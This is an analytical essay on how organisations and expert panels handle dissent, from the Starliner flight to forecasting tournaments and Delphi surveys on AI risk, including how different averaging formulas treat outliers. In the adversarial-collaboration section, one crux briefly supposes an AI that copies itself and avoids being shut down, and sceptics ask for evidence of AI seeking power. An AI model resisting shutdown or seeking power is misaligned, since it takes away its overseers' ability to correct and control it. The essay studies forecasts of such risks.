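NASA's formal procedure for dissent was in place during the crewed test flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule in 2024. Five of the capsule's thrusters failed as it approached the International Space Station, and it docked after the crew and controllers recovered four. NASA and Boeing then argued for weeks about whether the two astronauts could safely return in it. NASA brought the capsule back empty that September, and the astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

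NASA's investigators interviewed 66 people about how NASA and Boeing made decisions. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) quotes their finding that forceful people at both organisations presented data too optimistically, and that this discouraged dissent. One interviewee compared opposing them to "pushing a rock uphill." Some felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe, the reversal Lund described in 1986. SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) also lists a perception that leaders were dismissive of dissenting views among the findings.

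This is good evidence that a formal procedure alone does not make people feel able to disagree, but little evidence that the procedure is useless, because the cautious side got its way on the most important decision. The interviews also took place after the flight had become an embarrassment, which may have affected people's memories.

Outside judgments of the Starliner flight also changed. NASA's safety advisory panel commended the agency's handling of the flight in its report on 2024 (Tribou, 2025, *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*). But in February 2026, NASA put the flight in its most serious category of mishap, and its administrator blamed decision-making and leadership more than hardware. In June 2026, NASA and Boeing were still working through the investigators' findings (Spaceflight Now, 2026, *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch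 despite unclear timeline*).

The capsule landed safely without its crew, but another thruster failed on the way down and left no backup for one of its controls. The flight therefore gave evidence both to people who thought it could carry the astronauts and to people who thought it too risky. An organisation that acts on a warning usually loses the chance to find out whether the warning was right.

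### Counting the dissenters who were wrong

People remember Boisjoly because Challenger was destroyed. If it had landed safely, few people outside the industry would know he had objected, and his managers might have remembered him as the engineer who nearly delayed a launch needlessly. The WMD Commission called hindsight an occupational hazard for bodies like itself. Investigators who study only disasters also miss dissenters who warned of disasters that never happened.

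Suppose an organisation makes 1,000 launch decisions and ignores every objection. Ten of the launches end in disaster. Someone objects before eight of those ten, and before 10% of the launches that go well:

| Outcome | Someone objected | Nobody objected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disaster | 8 | 2 |
| No disaster | 99 | 891 |

The dissenters were right in only 8 of 107 cases, or about 7%. Investigators who look only at the disasters will find an ignored warning in 80% of them, and may therefore conclude that the organisation should listen to its dissenters.

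The objections were still valuable, because the chance of disaster was about 7% after an objection and 0.2% without one. Delaying every launch that drew an objection would be worthwhile if a disaster were more than about 12 times as bad as a delay, assuming a delay always prevents the disaster.

The result depends on the bottom row, which accident reports leave out. If someone had also objected before 80% of the successful launches, the objections would have given no information about which launches would fail, yet the investigators would have found the same eight warnings. This is plausible in a large organisation, where somebody is worried about almost any big decision and a thorough search of the e-mails will find them.

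Accident reports can show how information travelled. Mulloy didn't tell Aldrich about the O-rings, whatever the true risk was, and Rocha's e-mail would have deserved an answer even if the wing had been intact. But the reports can't show how often similar silences do no harm, or whether a different procedure would have changed the decision. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA's managers had mostly followed their normal rules, and that they and the engineers had gradually come to accept O-ring damage as routine. If she is right, giving dissenters a stronger voice on the night before the launch would have addressed only part of the problem.

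Measuring how often dissenters are right requires records of decisions that went well and badly. Drug regulation is a promising source because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) consults outside committees that vote in public. Committee members used to vote one at a time. The FDA switched to simultaneous voting in the late 2000s, partly because it was concerned that members were following earlier votes, as in the cascades described earlier.

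Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross (2019) compared the committees' recommendations from 2008 to 2015 with what the FDA then did. The agency went against its committees about a fifth of the time, and in about three-quarters of those cases it was more restrictive than they had advised. The study counts every disagreement between a committee and the agency, whatever happened later, but not disagreements within a committee. It also doesn't establish who was right. The cautious side is again hard to judge, because a drug that the FDA rejects doesn't build up a safety record among ordinary patients.

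Appeal courts routinely record individual dissents. In *Why (and When) Judges Dissent*, Lee Epstein, William Landes and Richard Posner (2011) found signs that American judges sometimes keep quiet about disagreements to avoid the downsides of dissenting. Dissents made the majority write longer opinions, which fits the laboratory finding that a dissenter makes a group work harder, but later judges rarely cited the dissents. Here too it is hard to tell who was right. A higher court may side with the dissenter, but it reviews few cases, often picks those that look doubtful, and is itself a panel that decides by vote.

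## Forecasting tournaments where experts argued about AI risk

Unlike accident inquiries, forecasting tournaments record each participant's probability before and after the discussion, so the organisers can see who changed their mind and, on questions that resolve soon, who was right.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Karger et al. (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, report that it had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Thirty-two of the experts specialised in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks, 9 in climate and 15 in long-run risks in general.

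The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts. Next, the organisers combined the teams so the two groups could argue with each other. Finally, each team read another team's written summary of its arguments, and members could revise their forecasts again.

The organisers paid for accuracy on questions that would have answers by 2030. They couldn't do that for questions about 2100, so they used reciprocal scoring. Forecasters gave their own estimate, predicted what other experts and superforecasters would say, and earned more the closer those predictions were. The organisers also gave prizes for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

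Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* gives the median forecasts for AI, and *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives those for all causes combined:

| Outcome by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.1% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| Anything causes a catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
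| Anything causes human extinction | 6% | 1% |

A catastrophe here means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, and extinction includes a fall in population to below 5,000. The experts in each row specialize in that risk. The 3% figure for extinction from AI comes from the answers of only 27 AI specialists.

The exact numbers are unreliable. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction, the median answer was 5% with one wording and about 1 in 15 million with another, which used odds. Wording probably affects superforecasters and specialists less, but nobody has measured how much less.

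### Why four months of argument changed so little

According to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, participants exchanged millions of words, but neither side materially moved the other. Their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differed by a factor of about eight. In principle, a single piece of evidence could have closed that gap if it were eight times as likely to turn up in a world heading for extinction as in one that was not, but the participants found no such evidence.

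Karger and colleagues suggest that people searched for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more on distant questions because they would not soon be proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

That fits the explanation, but worried people might misjudge the others for a simpler reason. People whose friends share a worry tend to think it is common. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading risk to humanity.

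Unshared information explains some of the disagreement. One expert recalled persuading quite a few people to raise their estimates by mentioning considerations they hadn't thought of and by clearing up misread questions. McCluskey (2023), who took part as a superforecaster, writes in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that he raised his estimate of extinction from natural causes from 0.01% to 2% after someone pointed out that the category included an alien invasion. Few other participants took the idea seriously, and it isn't clear from the record whose response was more sensible.

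But McCluskey thought discussion reached sharply diminishing returns after a couple of weeks, and other teams' summaries rarely contained anything important that his team had missed. By then the main arguments seem to have been shared information.

Relevant information may still have gone unshared, despite the millions of words written. The organisers spread the discussion over 59 questions, while McCluskey would have preferred to focus on a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. He didn't notice anyone with substantial machine learning expertise among the participants he met. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and the two groups had already been taking part for months when they met.

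On one question the experts did change their forecast, probably in the wrong direction. They first predicted that the largest AI training run of 2030 would use $10 billion of computing power, then lowered this to $180 million after the discussions. In 2023 McCluskey could already cite an estimate that Anthropic would spend up to $150 million on its next model. The change brought the experts closer to the superforecasters, so a chair would have thought the discussion was working.

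### What a lone forecaster met in a team

The published results give medians for each group but don't track individual members within their teams. Evidence about a lone forecaster's experience therefore has to come from participants' recollections and a few details of the data.

Superforecasters usually outnumbered experts. On extinction from AI, 88 superforecasters gave forecasts, along with 27 AI specialists and 44 other experts. On an optional question about the computing power used in the largest AI experiment, 33 superforecasters, two specialists and five other experts gave forecasts. McCluskey suspects that this imbalance created mild peer pressure against the specialists' position.

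Some dissenters may have gotten little response, rather than pressure to conform. One participant said that only about a third of his team joined the discussion. Another, who had put the chance of extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that people hadn't wanted to go above the estimates of around 10% in the background documents because they saw those as the highest respectable answer. This participant said that the tournament's results had hardly affected the 22% estimate.

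Reciprocal scoring should have protected people with unusual views. A forecaster could report a 40% risk and still win the prize by correctly predicting that everyone else would say 1%. But McCluskey thought the rule rewarded matching the median of participants he hadn't talked to, and he worried that it encouraged groupthink. Anyone who read the rule his way had a reason to move an unusual estimate towards that median.

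Superforecasters did better than experts at reciprocal scoring, which measures how well people predict others' forecasts, and the best scorers in both groups gave lower estimates of risk. This is weak evidence that the low estimates are right. The two groups predicted the experts' answers about equally well, and superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting one another. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together.

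At the other extreme, seven of the 163 people who forecast extinction from AI put the probability at exactly zero. *Variation in the extinction risk predictions* reports that six of them were superforecasters. No argument can rationally move a forecaster who means zero literally, because evidence multiplies the odds, and zero times anything is zero. Some of them may only have meant "negligible", but the recorded number doesn't show which they meant.

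### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

The institute then tried a more intensive method with fewer people, called an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents in a dispute work together to find out what divides them. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. They published a later version in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by members of the effective altruism community.

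The participants spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, forecasting, and arguing online and on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which includes the collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

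The concerned group's median odds began about 330 times as high as the sceptics' and ended about 210 times as high. Many participants said the changes to their forecasts had nothing to do with the arguments they had heard.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of this, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The concerned participants' summary of their own position began with the point that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, some of which seem unlikely. A reader of the full report noticed, though, that the sceptics' summary of that position left this point out.

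The missing point could matter a lot. Suppose a disaster happens only if five things all go wrong, each with a probability of 70%. The chance of disaster is then 17%. If instead humanity survives only if five things all go right, each with a probability of 70%, the chance of survival is 17% and the chance of disaster is 83%. Two people can use the same method and equally cautious numbers but reach very different estimates because they disagree about whether disaster or survival needs the long list of conditions.

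### What the two groups disagreed about

The participants' main job was to find cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's mind. They looked for cruxes that would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could do things such as copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to one of the top cruxes to close about 1.2 points (about 5%) of the 22.7-point gap between typical members of the two groups.

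A made-up example shows why even a good crux closes so little of the gap. Suppose a concerned participant thinks there is a 50% chance that testers will find this ability, and would put the risk of catastrophe at 24% if they do and 16% if they don't. A sceptic thinks the chance is 10%, and would put the risk at 0.75% if they do and 0.05% if they don't. Weighted by those chances, their current estimates are 20% and 0.12%. If the true chance of the finding is 30%, halfway between their forecasts, the expected gap falls from 19.9 percentage points to 18.1 once the result is known.

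All of that narrowing comes from their disagreement about what the testers will find. If both had put the chance of finding the ability at 30%, nobody could expect the answer to bring them closer on average, however important they both thought it was. If the testers find the ability, the gap in this example grows to about 23 points, because the concerned participant's estimate rises more than the other's.

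The real groups also cared about different evidence. The sceptics doubted theoretical arguments and wanted evidence of AI systems seeking power or helping to create lethal technologies. The concerned group cared more about progress in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Whether their peers would change their minds was a highly informative crux for both groups. Following peers is sensible if they know something, but it can also start a cascade in which people copy one another.

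The two sides agreed on more than their risk estimates for 2100 suggest. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90% that AI would surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant work by then, and the concerned group gave 88%. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery at 30%, and the concerned group at 40%.

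The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups disagreed about how soon AI will be far better than people at everything, how often it will develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics noted that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, has often been fatal for less intelligent ones, such as the large mammals on most continents.

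Participants in similar projects in other fields also rarely adopt the other side's view. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scientists who had taken part in such projects whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% said someone had, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated.

### Sceptics chosen for their scepticism

When the institute published its results, a superforecaster from the 2022 tournament argued online that the findings counted against the concerned group, because an argument is probably weak if clever people with good records spend weeks on it and remain unconvinced. A participant in the 2023 study objected that the organisers had chosen these superforecasters because they already thought the risk was low, so failing to persuade them was much weaker evidence than failing to persuade superforecasters picked at random.

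The first forecaster replied that the 2022 tournament had not selected superforecasters for scepticism, and they had barely changed their estimates either. The selected sceptics also started fairly close to ordinary superforecasters, at about 0.1% compared with 0.3% or 0.4%. Another commenter said that even sceptics could have found holes in their early thinking and raised their estimates by a few points, and that it was informative that they hadn't.

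The reply is reasonable, but if organisers pick people for their extreme estimates, some of those estimates will be extreme partly by accident. Second estimates will then tend to be closer to the middle even if nobody has been persuaded. Both medians moved in that direction, so the small convergence in 2023 may not show persuasion at all.

The organisers also chose the concerned participants because they were worried about AI risk, and those participants didn't adopt the sceptics' view after weeks of argument. If failing to convince opponents counts against an argument, it counts against the sceptics' argument too.

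### Which side forecast better

By mid-2025, the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of them were about how soon AI would reach particular scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, or win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Progress was faster than either group expected, as the Forecasting Research Institute found, but it surprised the superforecasters more:

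| What AI achieved | Probability experts gave | Probability superforecasters gave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The result on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The result on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| The result on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four results are not independent, because they all depend on how fast language models improved. Multiplying their ratios as if they were independent would give odds of about 65 to 1 that the experts had the better picture of AI. If the results amount to one surprise, the odds are more like 3 to 1.

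Experts in other fields also expected fast progress, but it didn't happen. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Experts also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air by more than superforecasters did. Most of these experts were not the AI specialists, but specialists may tend to expect too much of the technology they work on, and the AI specialists happened to work on one that took off.

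The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups performed about equally well across all 38 questions. The groups' median forecasts were much more accurate than those of typical individuals, who did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change.

The institute also found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and how high they put the risks for 2100. This is only weak evidence that skill makes no difference, because 38 questions measure skill roughly, and rough measurement can hide a real correlation. But the result gives no reason to dismiss either the high or the low forecasters as bad at forecasting.

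Even a clear victory on the short-run questions would settle little about 2100. A reader who gives equal weight to the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI gets an average of 1.7%. If the test results lead the reader to trust the experts three times as much as the superforecasters, the average rises only to 2.3%. That change also assumes that people who were right about mathematics tests will be right about extinction. Both sides in 2023 already expected very capable AI by 2100, so proof that AI is improving quickly doesn't resolve much of their disagreement.

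Karger and two colleagues had anticipated this problem before the tournament began. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), they wrote that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy is slow and nobody knows which short-run events are good proxies for long-run ones. More questions will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%.

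### The continuing panel and its 2026 update

The institute began its repeated surveys of experts, superforecasters and the public in June 2025. In the first three, experts spent a median of 44 minutes per survey and wrote over 460,000 words of reasons, according to Murphy and colleagues. Members don't debate one another in teams, so the panel shows how their views change as events unfold.

When the Forecasting Research Institute announced the first LEAP results, a reader objected that it had reported experts' probabilities for several scenarios although the survey hadn't asked for probabilities. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records the exchange, and the institute changed the wording. Anyone could check that objection against the questionnaire, which isn't possible for a claim about extinction in 2100.

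The panel's eighth survey, in April and May 2026, repeated a question from the first. Members rated how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took both surveys:

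| Group | Average rating in mid-2025 | Average rating in spring 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The superforecasters' forecasts moved about twice as far as the experts' did, and the gap between the two groups halved in nine months. This is consistent with the 2023 sceptics' statement that demonstrations would move them more than theory would. However, the panel's forecasts were public, so some superforecasters may have been responding to the experts' forecasts rather than to developments in AI.

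On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts. Among those who expect AGI before 2100, the median date is 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, and experts by 2030. Both groups predicted that the longest task AI could complete with 80% success would reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had reached three hours and six minutes.

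These questions are about how powerful AI will be, and panellists who agree on that can still disagree about the danger. After the 2022 tournament, the organisers asked participants how likely extinction by 2100 would be if AGI arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1% for extinction from any cause under that condition, compared with 0.225% for extinction from AI without it. The experts' medians were 6% and 2%. If both groups still hold those views, the experts' estimate would be six times the superforecasters' even if they agreed that AGI would arrive by 2070.

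## Expert surveys on AI risk, and how averaging treats the outlier

Panels usually have to publish a single number even when their members still disagree by a factor of six. How much an outlier affects that number depends on how the organisers collect the answers and which formula they use to combine them. AI risk panels often collect answers with the Delphi method or a variant called the IDEA protocol. The formula tends to get less attention, although it can change the result tenfold on a panel with one outlier.

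### The Delphi method and the IDEA protocol

Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Experts read the same briefing material, and each privately writes down an estimate and the reasons for it. A facilitator removes the names and sends everyone a summary of the estimates, the points of disagreement and the reasoning behind outlying answers. Each expert then privately revises or keeps their estimate, and the cycle repeats until the answers settle. Three rounds typically take three to four months.

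This procedure prevents information cascades in the first round, because nobody has heard anyone else's verdict. It also lets a person with an unshared fact pass it on without arguing with senior colleagues, provided she writes it down and the facilitator includes it in the summary.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) keeps the private estimates and adds a discussion between them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) used it in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* to estimate how much AI helps cybercriminals. Each expert first works alone and gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess for every quantity, along with their confidence that the truth lies in that range. Facilitators then lead a discussion that focuses on the largest disagreements, and superforecasters question the experts' reasons. Afterwards the experts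 estimate again alone, without having to agree or change their answers, and the organisers combine this second set of estimates.

### Do anonymity and second estimates help?

In *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (2001), Gene Rowe and George Wright counted the results of early experiments on Delphi groups. The groups were more accurate than the plain average of people who never saw one another's answers in 12 comparisons, less accurate in two, and tied in two. Against ordinary discussion groups, they were more accurate in five comparisons, less accurate in one, and tied in two. These experiments mostly tested the whole procedure, so they can't separate the effect of anonymity from the effect of reconsidering an answer.

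The kind of feedback forecasters receive seems to matter. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright showed some forecasters only statistics about the group's answers and others the reasons people had given. Those who saw reasons were less inclined to change their forecasts, but their changes tended to be improvements. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz, Heiko Rauhut and colleagues had 144 students estimate facts about Switzerland over several rounds. When the students saw one another's numbers, their answers moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group as a whole became no more accurate.

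The evidence on IDEA is thinner. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes an earlier workshop that Murray ran with other colleagues. It cites research by Hanea and colleagues in which the protocol's discussion step made estimates more accurate.

That workshop also shows how discussion can make people's errors more alike. Seven cybersecurity experts completed it in two groups, which saw the same five hacking exercises, from easy to very hard. For each exercise, the experts estimated the chance that criminals would succeed in creating malware if that exercise were the hardest the criminals' AI could solve. The starting figure, without AI, was 25%.

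One group concluded that an AI able to solve the hard exercises would help criminals a lot, because many of them have limited technical skills. The other decided that the exercises were too tidy to be good evidence about real attacks, and gave lower estimates. With only seven people, the split could be due to chance, but if the discussions produced it, the panel had closer to two independent opinions than seven.

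### The 2026 Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues ran their three rounds in September, October and November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them finished all three rounds. Experts rated only the kinds of risk they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems whose decisions nobody can explain.

For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points across five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming no new safeguards and once assuming pragmatic, cost-effective ones. Before the later rounds, they saw charts of everyone's answers, the anonymized comments and a summary of those comments written by an AI model. At least one summary, on misaligned AI, included a dissenting argument, the minority view that current systems have no goals of their own.

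| Risk | Chance of catastrophe without new safeguards | Chance with pragmatic safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Every figure in the table is a mean of the experts' probabilities. Saeri and colleagues caution that these means summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. The study's public web page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, opens with the finding that 18 of 24 risks reach 10%, and identifies the figures as means in a chart caption further down. The choice of formula matters because many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable, as Saeri and colleagues point out.

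A mean of 21.5% could come from a panel in which everyone says 21.5%, or from one in which a fifth of the members say 90% and the rest say about 4%. The real panel was probably somewhere in between, since Saeri and colleagues found that disagreement about severity was greatest in the tails. Typical severity scores clustered around "substantial", the middle level, but the experts differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe. They disagreed more about risks with no historical record, such as misalignment, than about risks with one, such as cybercrime.

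The published numbers allow a rough estimate of how much the experts disagreed. For dangerous capabilities, the mean was 21.5%, with a 95% range of 16.9% to 26.4%. That range shows how precisely the survey measured the average, not how widely opinions varied. About 120 experts claimed knowledge of this risk, so for the average to be this uncertain, individual answers must have a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of around 25 percentage points. Because nobody can answer below zero, a spread that wide suggests that many experts gave low figures and some gave very high ones. The median was probably well below the mean.

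Saeri and colleagues used a different rule for questions about who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for it. On a five-point scale, they declared a consensus if at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median and more than 60% fell exactly on it. With 100 raters, ten could give the opposite answer to the other 90 without preventing a "consensus". They did not apply this rule to severity.

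### A median in the middle and a mixture at the end

Murray and colleagues' final formula gives every expert equal weight, however unusual the answer. They use the median to reduce the impact of outliers, but only when summarising first-round answers as feedback for the discussion. Their final results therefore do not seem to mute outliers more than Saeri and colleagues' do.

In the final step, a computer simulation picks an expert at random, uses that expert's estimates for every stage of an attack, and calculates the resulting damage. It repeats this many times and combines the results, so each expert on a panel of nine supplies a ninth of them.

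Combining each expert's estimates before averaging across experts preserves more of an outlier's view than averaging each stage first. Suppose an attack has three stages that must all succeed. Nine experts give each stage a 10% chance, and a tenth gives each an 80% chance. Multiplying each expert's estimates gives 0.1% for the whole attack for nine of them and 51.2% for the tenth, and the mean is 5.2%. Averaging each stage first gives 17% per stage, or 0.5% for the whole attack. Using the median for each stage gives 0.1% for the whole attack.

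The companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applied the method with nine cybersecurity experts. For a ransomware attack on a small company, the average estimate of AI's effect was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated results, because a minority of very bad ones pulled it up. The median would have been much lower. Murray and colleagues still think their method probably underestimates risks with extreme tails, because experts gave ranges for the average outcome, not the worst cases. They recommend modelling those risks separately.

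### Twenty answers and three formulas

Suppose 19 members of a panel put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and one puts it at 20%. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by 20. The median is the average of the two middle answers. Taking the geometric mean of odds means converting each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplying the 20 odds together, taking the twentieth root and converting the result back into a probability.

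| Panel | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19 say 0.1%, one says 20% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 0.13% |
| 19 say 20%, one says 0.1% | 19% | 20% | 16% |

If the organisation acts whenever the estimate exceeds 1%, the alarmed member of the first panel triggers action under the mean but not under the other two formulas. In the second panel, the organisation acts under all three, so the lone sceptic never changes the outcome.

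With the mean, the alarmed member needs to give an estimate of only 18.1% to push the panel over the 1% threshold. A lone sceptic who answers 0% can pull the mean below 1% only if the other 19 members are at 1.05% or less. When the threshold is low, the mean therefore gives a lone alarmed member far more influence than a lone calm one. With the geometric mean of odds, the alarmed member would have to give odds of about 100 quadrillion to one in favour of catastrophe to reach the threshold.

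Real surveys have similar gaps between the mean and the median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

On questions about dates, extreme sceptics can move the mean instead. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey from the early 2010s that asked when AI would be able to do most human jobs about as well as people. The median answer for the year by which this had an even chance of happening was 2040, and the mean was 2081. Respondents could pick a year at most a few decades before 2040, but as late as 5000. In a group of 72 people, changing one answer from 2040 to 5000 would raise the mean by 41 years.

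### What the outlier might know

Taking the mean of the first panel's estimates amounts to assuming that exactly one member is right and that each is equally likely to be that member. The alarmed member then has a one in 20 chance of being right, and the panel's estimate is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 20%, or 1.1%. If her actual chance of being right is *q*, the estimate should be *q* × 20% + (1 − *q*) × 0.1%, which exceeds 1% when *q* is above about 4.5%.

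Suppose instead that all 20 members began at 0.1% and she then saw a test result that raised her estimate to 20%. If the others trusted the result, they would move to 20% too, and the panel's estimate should also be 20%. None of the three formulas gives that answer, because they combine the members' estimates without the evidence behind them. Delphi and IDEA ask for written reasons so that members can share that evidence.

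The median is better if the outlier is probably a mistake. Two participants in the 2025 malware workshop had misread the question, and the organisers dropped their answers after talking to them. In the ransomware study, one expert apparently overlooked the starting figure and gave an estimate one third as large. Asking an expert what she meant by an outlying answer is safer than removing it automatically, because a rule that discards the most extreme answers will discard a lone dissenter's whether she is right or wrong.

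The geometric mean of odds makes more sense when members have seen roughly the same evidence but interpret it differently. Also, if everyone learns something that doubles the odds of catastrophe, it gives the same result whether members update before or after the panel combines their answers. With the arithmetic mean of probabilities, the first panel reaches 1.9% if members update first and 2.2% if the panel combines first.

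The ransomware study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, checks whether each expert gave wider uncertainty ranges when further from the group's mean. A reasonable person who disagrees with equally informed colleagues should be less sure. The correlation between distance and uncertainty ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across the experts, with an average of 0.38. But the test assumes that everyone has the same information, as the paper acknowledges. It would give a bad score to an expert who was far from the group, confident and right because of a fact the others didn't have.

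### When the majority shares an error

The case for following 19 people over one depends on the 19 making different mistakes. Suppose each of *n* estimates has an error of the same typical size, and each pair of errors has correlation *ρ*. Together they are then worth *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent estimates. If the lone member's errors are unrelated to the others', and she is about as reliable as each of them, her weight should rise as theirs shrinks:

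| Correlation between the errors of the 19 | Independent estimates they are worth | Weighted mean | Weighted geometric mean of odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 19 | 1.1% | 0.13% |
| 0.1 | 6.8 | 2.7% | 0.20% |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 5.1% | 0.40% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 7.0% | 0.67% |
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 1.6% |

With a correlation of 0.3, which is plausible among people who read the same papers, 19 experts provide only about as much information as three independent ones. The geometric mean of odds crosses the 1% threshold only if the correlation is above about 0.7. Nobody knows the true correlation on AI risk panels, and measuring it would require many questions with known answers.

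Alarmed experts can share errors too. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. Perhaps they hadn't heard the arguments, or perhaps worried people are more likely to study the subject. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteer for surveys of AI risk may be more concerned than experts in general. Before the public event at Harvard, the audience, who had also chosen to come, estimated the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 50.5% on average, three times the researchers' mean.

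Panels of AI models may rarely produce an outlier, in which case a formula that protects outliers would make little difference. Lorenz and Fritz had five simulated experts, all played by the same model, estimate cybersecurity risks and the effect of melting ice sheets on sea levels. Their estimates agreed with those of human panels on most quantities. But in the ransomware study, the simulated experts differed from one another less than the human experts did, and gave much lower estimates of some quantities, such as the damage per attack. The human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk could be ten or more times higher than the simulated panel's.

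### Zeros and exaggeration

The geometric mean of odds fails if anyone answers zero, because a single zero makes the combined estimate zero, even if the other 19 members say 20%. Likewise, a single answer of exactly 100% makes the combined estimate 100%. The seven zeros in the 2022 forecasting tournament would have reduced the combined estimate of extinction from AI to zero.

Analysts can replace zero with a small number, but the result depends on which one. For the panel of 19 who say 20% and one who says zero, replacing the zero with one in 10,000 gives a combined estimate of 14%. Using one in a million gives 12%, and one in a billion gives 9%.

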